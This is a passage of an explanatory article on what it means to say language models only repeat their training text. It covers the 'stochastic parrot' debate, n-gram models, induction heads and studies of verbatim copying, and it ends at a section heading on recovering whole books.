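# What it can mean to say that language models repeat what they have seen

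## What do people mean by saying a language model repeats what it has seen?

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models of this kind, and more than a billion people now use them, for everything from letters to computer code. The models learn from text that people wrote, and a common objection is that they only repeat it. The objection is best known by the phrase "stochastic parrot", which four researchers coined in 2021. People can mean quite different things by the phrase, and experiments can test only some of them.

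### How a language model is made

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The choice usually involves chance, which is the "stochastic" part, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

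The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that start out random and are set during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token of a vast body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next tokens higher probabilities. The error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For example, if the text reads "three plus five equals eight" and the model gave "eight" a probability of 1/4, the error is log 4, about 1.39. If the probability rises to 1/2, the error falls to log 2, about 0.69.

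This rule doesn't determine how the model reaches a good prediction. The model could reduce its error by storing the sentence or by learning to add. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the common description of these systems as "just" predicting the next token covers what developers train a model to do, but not how the model does it.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make it answer, developers use post-training, which means training it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on its own attempts at a task. Training on attempts is called reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the ones that scored well more likely.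 For a mathematics problem, the score can simply be whether the final number is right. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of repetition because the model itself wrote the text that becomes more likely.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text they continue from, so the steps can work like notes on scrap paper. A passage in which the model reviews or questions what it has already written is called a reflection.

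### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the argument behind the parrot in 2020, a year before the name appeared. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. They defined meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand is to get from e to i. The intent concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to a window.

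In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and in time can predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O reuses something B used to say in reply to similarly worded messages ("Cool idea, great job!"), and A makes sense of it. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

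One reply is that O would manage if it overheard enough conversation. Bender and Koller answered that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is the weakest step in their argument, at least as a prediction about behaviour, because it treats memorised pairs as the only alternative to understanding meaning. An octopus that had worked out a method of addition from overheard sums could answer a sum nobody had ever sent down the cable, even if it had never seen any of the objects people talk about.

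The paper's appendix contains a test of this. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". The broader claim was wrong, because GPT-3, which had pretraining and no post-training, was already doing small sums later in 2020. The problem is now too easy to be a useful test of a chatbot. Their theoretical argument is harder to refute, partly because it is narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, which excludes nearly every model the public now uses. They also granted that the unit tests in published computer code, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs, could supply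 some of the missing link between form and meaning.

*Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a symposium that the philosophy blog Daily Nous ran in July 2020, includes two comparisons to parrots. Justin Khoo wrote that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do. Regina Rini called GPT-3 "a statistically abstracted representation of the contents of millions of minds" and imagined a near future in which people no longer bother to check whether they are dealing with a human or a "statistical parrot". Bender now names Rini's phrase and Russell's "randomized parrots" as forerunners of "stochastic parrots".

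The popular phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Most of the paper is about the energy that training consumes, the biases of text from the internet, and datasets too large for anyone to document. The parrot appears in a section on why readers find sense in machine-written text. There, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by statistics on which forms tend to go together but "without any reference to meaning". Just before this, they say that no intention to communicate lies behind such text, and that it doesn't rest on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking.

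"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that introduced the term, makes two points that are often overlooked. It acknowledges that newer models, unlike older ones that looked only at the last few words, take in much longer stretches of text and stay seemingly coherent over paragraphs. It also treats word-for-word copying as separate from parroting. It warns that large models can be prompted to give up personal information from their training data, and it sets this risk apart from the others because it does not depend on the output seeming coherent.

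### What the authors say now

The phrase soon spread beyond its four authors. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and by then the phrase was well on the way to becoming a general-purpose insult. Two of the authors discussed it again in 2026.

In the May post *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and that it therefore makes no sense to say an experiment has refuted it. Bender also says that the output is a remix of the training data and not usually direct regurgitation.

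Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* in March. In it, Mitchell distinguishes a language model from the larger systems that companies build on top of one. The parrot metaphor was about the model, and Mitchell does not apply it to a product that also searches the web, runs code and uses a calculator. If a chatbot passes a sum to a calculator, a right answer is little evidence of what its model learned, so a test of the model has to be run with the calculator off.

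Even on Bender's position, part of the phrase can be checked, because a description can be accurate or inaccurate. Whether a model joins sequences it has observed according to how often they combine is a question about how the model works. Whether it does so "without any reference to meaning" depends on what meaning requires, and test scores don't affect Bender's definition of meaning or her argument about it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) challenges only the checkable part. It sets the term itself aside and formulates a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that patterns in the tokens, such as which ones occur together and in what surface order, ultimately explain everything a model does. It then uses tasks modelled on invented languages to argue against that hypothesis. Good results on these tasks count against the strong hypothesis, but Bender can consistently say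 that she never held it.

Sympathetic readers also have trouble with the original wording. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) goes through the 2021 passage line by line and defends most of it, arguing that training data carries the surface of communication without the intent underneath. Salvaggio's comparison is that a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the passage's denial that a model's text rests on any model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry now tunes these models, through human feedback and other methods, to suit an imagined reader.

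### Seven claims under one label

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". It objects that critics who can no longer defend one claim can switch to another without saying so. The verdicts below are the post's own. The last column sorts the claims by what it would take to decide them.

| Version | What it claims | Verdict | What would decide it |
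|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model only follows statistical transitions between tokens | Dead, and never alive | Experiment |
| Optimization-artifact | Its competence is brittle pattern-matching that collapses on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Experiment |
| Unreasoning | Its internal process is the wrong kind to be reasoning | Ill or dead | Experiment, once someone specifies the right kind |
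| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs, because training has ended | Dead | Partly experiment, partly what counts as revising |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Ill | Partly experiment, partly what counts as a goal |
| Social-normative | It cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no part in giving reasons | Caged and unkillable | A view of what reasoning is, and society's choices |
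| Spiritual | It lacks consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | Unkillable | A theory of mind |

The post is openly partisan and unfair in places. Its author reads the 2021 sentence as a description of a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. But Bender and colleagues themselves contrasted newer models with the old short-range ones. The list also omits the claim that Bender and Koller pressed hardest, that words learned from text alone have no connection to things. It is still useful because it shows which disputes data can help resolve.

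The claims about meaning, accountability and consciousness are serious. When a machine-written text does harm, it matters a good deal whether anybody answers for it, and the 2021 paper was right to raise this early. But no test of behaviour can settle these claims, because they concern what a speaker has to be, not what it produces. A system that wrote word for word what an accountable person would write would still not be accountable. The rest of the discussion leaves these claims out and covers only the factual question of how much, and what, a model carries over from its training text into its answers.

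### Five things a model could be repeating

Bender's word "remix" is a good place to start, because it leaves open the size of the pieces. A remix can use whole verses, or single notes, or just the beat. With language models there are at least five candidates. In order from the most literal to the most general, they are passages, short word sequences, solutions to familiar problems, methods, and habits of reasoning. A single school problem can show how they differ:

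*A baker fills 6 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 57 rolls. How many rolls are left?*

Suppose a model with no calculator attached writes out two steps, 6 × 24 = 144 and 144 − 57 = 87, and answers 87. What did it do?

The model may have recited a solution from its training data, perhaps from a homework site that carried this exact problem. This is verbatim reproduction, meaning output that matches a passage of the training text word for word or nearly so. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. The direct check is to search the training text for the output, but a match proves little for an answer this short, since everyone who solves the problem writes much the same thing. A better check is to change the problem. If the baker now sells 58 rolls and the model still answers 87, it was reciting.

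Another possibility is that there was no such page and the model relied on patterns in short stretches of text. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and a model that follows n-gram statistics picks whatever most often came after the last few tokens in its training data. It writes "87" after "144 − 57 =" because that is what tables of sums have there. The evidence would favour this reading over recitation if the answer as a whole matched no document, each token in it was the one to expect from the few tokens before it, and changes further back had no effect. Older n-gram models usually used five words or fewer, as Bender and colleagues mention. When such a model predicts the number after "The number of rolls left is", it cannot take into account whether the baker filled six trays or seven. How well this reading fits may also depend on the stage of pretraining, since *Language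 Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models overfit to longer and longer n-grams as pretraining goes on.

A solution template is a remembered solution tied to the look of a familiar problem. School books contain many problems in which somebody fills containers and then partly empties them, and nearly all are solved by multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third. A model with this template can solve such a problem with new numbers, or with crates of apples instead of trays of rolls. Success on these variations would favour templates over n-grams as an explanation, because the model has to carry numbers from the start of the problem to the right places in the solution, across more text than a short sequence covers. A template fails when the problem changes but looks the same. If the baker fills 6 trays with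 24 rolls each and sells 57 *cakes*, all 144 rolls are left, but a model that follows the template subtracts 57 and answers 87.

A procedure is a method, such as long addition, that gives right answers for inputs the model has not seen. Here it would mean working out which quantities affect the number of rolls and then doing the arithmetic, whatever the numbers. Answers that follow the structure of the problem even when its appearance misleads would favour a procedure over a template. For example, the model would give 144 when the baker sells cakes. It would give 87 when an archivist has 6 shelves of 24 ledgers and damp has ruined 57 of them, a story unlikely to appear in a school book. It would also give right answers when the numbers are much longer than those in ordinary exercises. None of this would be conclusive, because a large enough stock of templates could produce right answers to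 any particular set of altered problems. The case for a procedure gets stronger as the alterations get more varied, and stronger again if researchers can find the steps of the method inside the network.

The two can also occur in one answer. A model might use a template to choose which numbers to multiply and subtract, but do the arithmetic by a sound procedure. It would then answer the cake problem with 87 without making any arithmetic errors.

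The most general candidate is a reasoning habit, a way of reasoning about any subject, such as checking a result, going back to try another route, or setting a subgoal. In its chain of thought, the model might add 87 and 57 to see whether they make 144, or stop at the word "cakes" and reread the question. Neither habit is specific to counting rolls. The model could have picked up such habits from proofs, programmers' debugging notes or reinforcement learning.

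The case for a habit over a procedure would be stronger if the model made the same moves on subjects that share no method with arithmetic, such as reading a contract, and if those moves affected the result. To test the effect, an experimenter can change 144 to 134 in the written work and let the model carry on from there. A model that only executes the procedure subtracts 57 and reports 77, while a model with a working habit of checking goes back and finds the error. A third possibility is that the model writes "let me double-check", appears to check, and confirms 77. It has then learned to write the way people do when they check their work, but not to catch the error, which is about as close to the everyday meaning of parroting as anything on this list.

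In a broad sense, everything a model can do comes from its training, and this is compatible with all five readings. It is equally true of a pupil who learned long division at school. The complaint that a model *only* repeats its training data is persuasive because it suggests the most literal readings, recitation and word statistics, but people often defend it with evidence of templates.

A model can also fit more than one reading on the list. The same system can recite a famous speech word for word, be misled by the cakes example, and add two long numbers that nobody has added before. A proof of a theorem that was open until last month cannot be recited as a whole, though parts of it may be, and its methods may all be old. Which readings fit can depend on the task, the model and the stage of training, so a finding about one reading on one kind of problem does not automatically apply to other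 readings or problems.

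## Is a language model a very large table of word-sequence counts?

Short word sequences are the easiest to study of the five things a model could be repeating, because engineers were building programs that repeat them long before ChatGPT. These programs, called n-gram models, contain no neural network, only counts of which words follow which. Comparing them with modern models shows that counts can account for a large share of individual next words. However, at least one mechanism inside modern models' networks cannot be a store of counts.

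### Building one by hand

An n-gram model calculates the probability of the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it:

P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) = count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁ wₙ) / count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bottom of the fraction is how often those n − 1 tokens occur in the training text, and the top is how often wₙ comes straight after them. Suppose the training text is just three sentences, with each word or full stop as one token:

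*The baker sold the rolls. The baker burned the cakes. The dog ate the rolls.*

With n = 2, only the last word matters, and the whole model fits in a small table.

| Last word | What came next, and how often |
|---|---|
| the | baker 2, rolls 2, cakes 1, dog 1 |
| baker | sold 1, burned 1 |
| dog | ate 1 |
| sold, burned, ate | the 1 (for each) |
| rolls | full stop 2 |
| cakes | full stop 1 |

A program can generate text from this table by starting with "the" and repeatedly picking a next word according to the counts. It picks "dog" with probability 1/6. The only option after "dog" is "ate", and the only option after "ate" is "the". It then picks "cakes" with probability 1/6, and a full stop ends the sentence. "The dog ate the cakes" is a good sentence that isn't in the training text. The same table can also produce "The baker sold the baker sold the dog", because only the last word affects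 the choice of the next one.

Lengthening the context by setting n = 3 stops the rambling, but with so little text, the model can then only repeat its three training sentences. Its only choices are between "baker" and "dog" at the start of a sentence, and between "sold" and "burned" after "the baker". Every word after the verb is fixed. For example, "rolls" is the only word that follows "ate the" in the text.

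### Why the table runs out

Counting more text fills in more of the table but still leaves almost all of it empty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token sequences. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the full training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at about 4.6 × 10¹² tokens. Each position in that text starts at most one five-token sequence, so the text contains at most one in 68 billion of the possible sequences.

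This calculation exaggerates the problem, because most of the missing sequences are gibberish no one would write. But sensible sequences are missing too. In the bakery example, the three-word model cannot continue "the dog burned" because "dog burned" never occurs, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The usual remedy is backing off, which means dropping the earliest word and trying again with the shorter context. "Burned" on its own does occur, and "the" follows it. Standard backoff also does this when a context occurs but a particular next word never follows it. For example, "cakes" never follows "ate the", so the three-word model gives it a probability of zero. If "cakes" turns up, the error, −log p, is infinite. Backing off to "the" gives "cakes" a probability of 1/6, which the modeller has to scale down so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

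### How well counts predict human text

Older n-gram models were limited to five-word sequences partly because of storage. A table of every five-token sequence in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes both the table and the limit. It sorts every position in the text by the tokens that start there, which puts all occurrences of any sequence next to each other. A program can then count a sequence of any length in milliseconds. To predict a token, the program finds the longest run of text just before it that also occurs in the training data, and counts which tokens followed that run there.

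They tested this on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of a public collection called the Pile as training data. First they removed training documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The unlimited model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a five-token model.

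The program, which only counts, did best when the match was long, and was right more than 75% of the time when at least 15 preceding tokens matched. It was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names such as "Trinity College" once they had begun. It was not very good at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

The test also shows where the counts fail. For over 90% of tokens, the four tokens before them occurred together in the training data, so the five-token model usually had counts to use, but four tokens are too little context to predict the next one well. Longer contexts are more informative, but they soon have no match in the training data. In half of all cases, the longest match was six tokens or fewer. The problem is worse when generating text. Liu and colleagues found that mixing the counts into a neural model's predictions could harm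 its writing, because the counts sometimes favoured irrelevant tokens.

Mixing did improve predictions of human text. GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, the same text that supplied the counts. If it had already contained all of those counts and used them well, adding them should have made little difference. But its perplexity (the exponential of its average error, which would be 1 for perfect prediction) fell from 6.51 to 5.85. So GPT-J was not a complete copy of the table, though it could still have been a compressed, inexact one.

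### How well counts describe a neural model

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, studied this by trying to match a model's predictions instead of the text. The models were transformers, the type of network behind nearly all well-known chatbots. Nguyen trained a small one on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia. Nguyen also counted the n-grams in both datasets.

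The rules in this study are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can keep it, drop it, or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows those exact words. Another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog", which makes sense if it doesn't matter whether the dog is tired or brown. There are 378 distinct rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both had the same top token.

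| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 480 million tokens | 4.4 billion tokens |
| Model size | 160 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Model's top token matches the best of 378 rules | 79% | 68% |
| Model's top token matches one fixed backoff rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Model's top token matches the actual text | 69.6% | 54.9% |

Some of the matches behind the 79% are bound to be luck, because Nguyen chose each rule from 378 options after seeing the model's prediction. The fixed backoff rule, which always uses the longest context it can find, is a fairer test of whether the model works like a table of counts, and it does much worse. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because the study gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. Working out which parts of a context matter may be most of what the network does.

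The rules did capture something about the model's uncertainty as well as its first choice. Nguyen also measured the distance between the model's full set of probabilities and each rule's, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven.

Some of the remaining 21% and 32% is noise. When Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders, the predictions on which the models disagreed tended to fit the rules badly. Some must depend on text more than seven tokens back or on patterns within the prompt, which the rules leave out. Nguyen also suggests that models may apply similar rules to categories of words instead of particular words, but doesn't say how much each factor contributes.

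Percentages of tokens can also mislead because they give every token equal weight. In a written solution to the bakery problem about trays and rolls, most tokens are predictable filler. A model's predictions could match the counts on nine tokens out of ten and differ only at the numbers, which determine whether the answer is right.

A 2025 follow-up, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, covered models of up to 12 billion parameters. It used three quantities to predict the log probability a model gives to a word: how common the word is, its five-word n-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words around it. At an early peak in training, these explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. They later explained less, especially in the largest models, but still at least half. The largest models were already beating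 the smaller ones on standard tests during this decline. So simple word statistics describe a model best early in training, before it is much use. Even then, a good fit doesn't show that the network works by looking up counts, since any competent predictor will give common continuations high probabilities.

### Models with a table built in

In 2026, some developers began building n-gram tables into their models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such module, called Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The paper's starting point is that ordinary transformers waste computation on stock phrases. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. In one published example, a model took about six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to "Diana, Princess of Wales"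 as a person, a result that a table could supply in one step.

Engram uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a large table. The entries are learned vectors, not counts, and they don't directly determine the next token. Engram compares them with the rest of the context to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that suppresses entries that don't fit. The result then goes through the remaining layers.

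Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which used 5.7 billion of them for a table. The model with the table did better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (60.4% against 57.4%), and its lead was larger on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.9% against 50.9%). They attribute this to the table freeing the early layers for other work. In smaller trials, models did best when the table got about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that could go either to it or to the rest of the model, and did worse as its share grew beyond that.

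They also switched the table off in a trained model. Scores on factual tests dropped to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. The model had learned to depend on the table, so removing it suddenly may exaggerate the damage. Still, the model relied on stored sequences much more for remembering facts, such as who someone was, than for answering questions about a passage in the prompt.

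Released models now use such tables on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the rest of the network. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller model in which n-gram tables make up 46% of all parameters. These models therefore do contain a giant table of word sequences, but the developers added it to a network that does much else.

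### Is it just a Markov chain?

The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* rejected the Markovian version of the parrot claim. Yet Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that any language model with a limited context window is equivalent to a Markov chain. Both can be right because they define the chain's state differently.

A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In the two-word bakery model, the state is the last word. Zekri and colleagues instead take the state to be all the text in the context window, which holds as much as a model can take in at once. When the model generates a token, it moves to a new state by adding that token to the end of the text and, if the window is full, dropping the oldest one.

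With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and a person could check the whole table by eye. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³², while the model was trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has a window of a million tokens, so even with a vocabulary of only 50,000, the number of states would have about 4.7 million digits.

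Being a chain of this kind puts few limits on a model. Identical windows must give identical probabilities, and text that has dropped out of the window can't affect them. Within those limits, the model can compute the probabilities in any way, including with a lookup table or a method of long addition that is correct for every sum that fits in the window. The theorem describes a model's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other.

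Zekri and colleagues use the mathematics of Markov chains to prove that if such a model keeps generating, its prompt eventually stops affecting what it writes. Their bound on how long this takes depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another. That probability is at most one divided by the number of full windows, so for GPT-3 the bound guarantees nothing until the model has written more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

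The statement that a language model is "just a Markov chain" is true if each state is a whole context, but people tend to hear it as a claim about the last few words. Someone who replies that the model "is not Markovian" usually means that the last few words aren't enough to predict its output, which is also true. "Non-Markovian" can also describe the text instead of the model, as it does in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026), which treats the model's finite memory as one source of error in predicting such data. It is more useful to ask how many tokens back the model's predictions depend on, and what it does with those tokens.

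### Continuing a pattern nobody has written before

The best evidence that a language model is not a table of word-sequence counts comes from a simple mechanism called an induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads as attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, these heads make B more likely to come next.

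Suppose the prompt contains "quartz lemon", then some other words, then "quartz" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. At every position, the earlier head copies in information about the token just before it. The vector at "lemon" now also records that "quartz" came before.
2. At the second "quartz", the later head looks for positions whose vectors record a preceding "quartz", and finds "lemon".
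3. The later head copies "lemon" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The first step is essential. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "lemon" and the second "quartz" initially have no information in common, so a single layer can't connect them.

To test for induction heads, researchers generate a sequence of random tokens and repeat it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the pair "quartz lemon" may well occur somewhere in trillions of tokens of training text. But stored counts wouldn't help predict the repetition, because they would favour whatever usually follows "quartz" over the token that followed it earlier in the sequence. Longer random sequences almost certainly aren't in the training text at all. The chance that a given run of five random tokens appears in OLMo 2's training data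 is at most one in 68 billion. An induction head can still continue the pattern, because it applies the same rule to any tokens. Olsson and colleagues accordingly say that these heads are "not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics".

One could fairly describe the head as doing n-gram prediction with the prompt as its training text. Even on that description, the model has a procedure for finding a pattern in new text and continuing it, though the procedure is copying. It learned the procedure in training and takes the words from the prompt.

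Disabling the heads confirms that models rely on them, at least in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models predict synthetic token sequences and then disabled all their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

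Large models are harder to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the mechanism gets more complex as models grow but keeps the same core principle. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most of what large models learn from their prompts. Their evidence for this was mainly correlational, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a second proposed mechanism. Even if they are right, an induction head has no answer to copy when the prompt asks for 144 − 57 and doesn't contain 87, so the model needs some other circuit to do the subtraction.

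## How much of what models write is copied from their training text?

The most literal form of repeating is copying whole passages, which researchers measure in two ways. Some let a model write normally and check how much of its output also appears in its training text. Others try to make the model reproduce a particular text. In ordinary output, most sequences of more than a few words are new, yet researchers have recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a commercial chatbot.

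*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, provides useful terms for what these studies measure. Regurgitation is when a model produces a near-exact copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to do this. Memorisation is the property of the model that makes both possible.

### How new is ordinary output?

The usual measure is the novelty curve, which gives, for each n, the share of n-grams in a generated text that do not occur in the training data. Suppose the training text is again the three bakery sentences (*The baker sold the rolls. The baker burned the cakes. The dog ate the rolls.*) and a model writes "The dog ate the cakes." Every two-token sequence in this sentence occurs in the training text. One of its four three-token sequences is new ("ate the cakes"), as are two of its three four-token sequences and both five-token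 ones. For n from 1 to 5, the curve's values are therefore 0%, 0%, 25%, 67%, and 100%.

The curve means little on its own, because people often reuse each other's phrases too. To see how much overlap to expect, researchers need human writing of the same kind that is not in the training data.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, drew such curves for GPT-2 and three smaller models, using a set of tests called RAVEN. They gave each model the beginning of a held-out document and compared its continuation with the real one. In the three models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% and 31%. Most of the models' sequences of five or more words were new, and beyond six words, the share of new sequences was higher in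 the models' text than in the human text. The models put familiar short phrases together in unfamiliar ways. In one model, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. But GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of over 1,000 words.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the exercise with the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They used Rusty-DAWG, a search index they built for this. They first compared the models' text with held-out documents from the Pile, and the models looked more original than people. But this baseline was contaminated, because a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data and 2.4% appeared there in full. The result changed when they switched to Reddit posts and scientific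 papers written after the Pile was complete.

| Share of sequences that are new | Largest Pythia model | Later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Larger models produced less novel text. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest sequence ending at that token that also occurs in the Pile. The average length was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for the later human text. Much of the copied material was boilerplate, such as a software licence that appears 45,000 times in the Pile.

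The two studies disagree about both short and long sequences. RAVEN's models were less novel than people in short sequences and more novel in long ones, while the Pythia model was more novel in short sequences and less novel in long ones. Contamination may explain some of the difference in long sequences, since RAVEN's human text came from the same collections as the training data. The sampling method probably matters for short sequences. RAVEN's models could choose only among the 40 most likely tokens, and similar restrictions made the Pythia model less novel too. When it always took the most likely token, only 69% of its ten-token sequences were new, instead of 93%. So even on one dataset, a model's rate of copying depends on how its text is sampled.

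In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave that year's chatbots everyday requests, such as for a tutorial or a short story. The chatbots included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in this text. Fifty characters is about eight words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing.

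Text of the same kinds written by people typically had no matches, although some film reviewers had plagiarised so heavily that the human average for reviews was over 7%. Some of the chatbots' overlap was probably memorised and not just journalistic cliché, because the overlap in their news articles was almost twice as high for events from before the end of their training data as for later events.

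### What does a match show?

For OLMo, whose training data is public, anyone can run this kind of search on a single answer. OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, compares an answer with the model's full 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the post-training data. It uses the infini-gram search engine and takes about four and a half seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
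2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches with unusual words.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the whole question and answer.

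A match proves that the wording was there for the model to learn, but not that the model learned it from that document, or at all. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that a statement is true. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem that involves choosing 4 things out of 10, and OLMoTrace finds the line of working that ends in 210, word for word, in the post-training data. OLMo may have recalled that line, but the match is weak evidence that it did, because the calculation is routine and OLMo could have produced the same line by working it out. The absence of a match is also weak evidence that the model didn't copy, because changing one word is enough to break a match.

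Testing a model on text it cannot have seen shows how often it reproduces passages because they are predictable rather than memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages from after the training cutoff, so predictability accounted for about a quarter of the exact matches in the training data. The same method can detect memorised text that a model would never produce in practice. Some 50-token passages from books counted as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even though its probability of producing them was as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text was even less probable.

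### Recovering whole books

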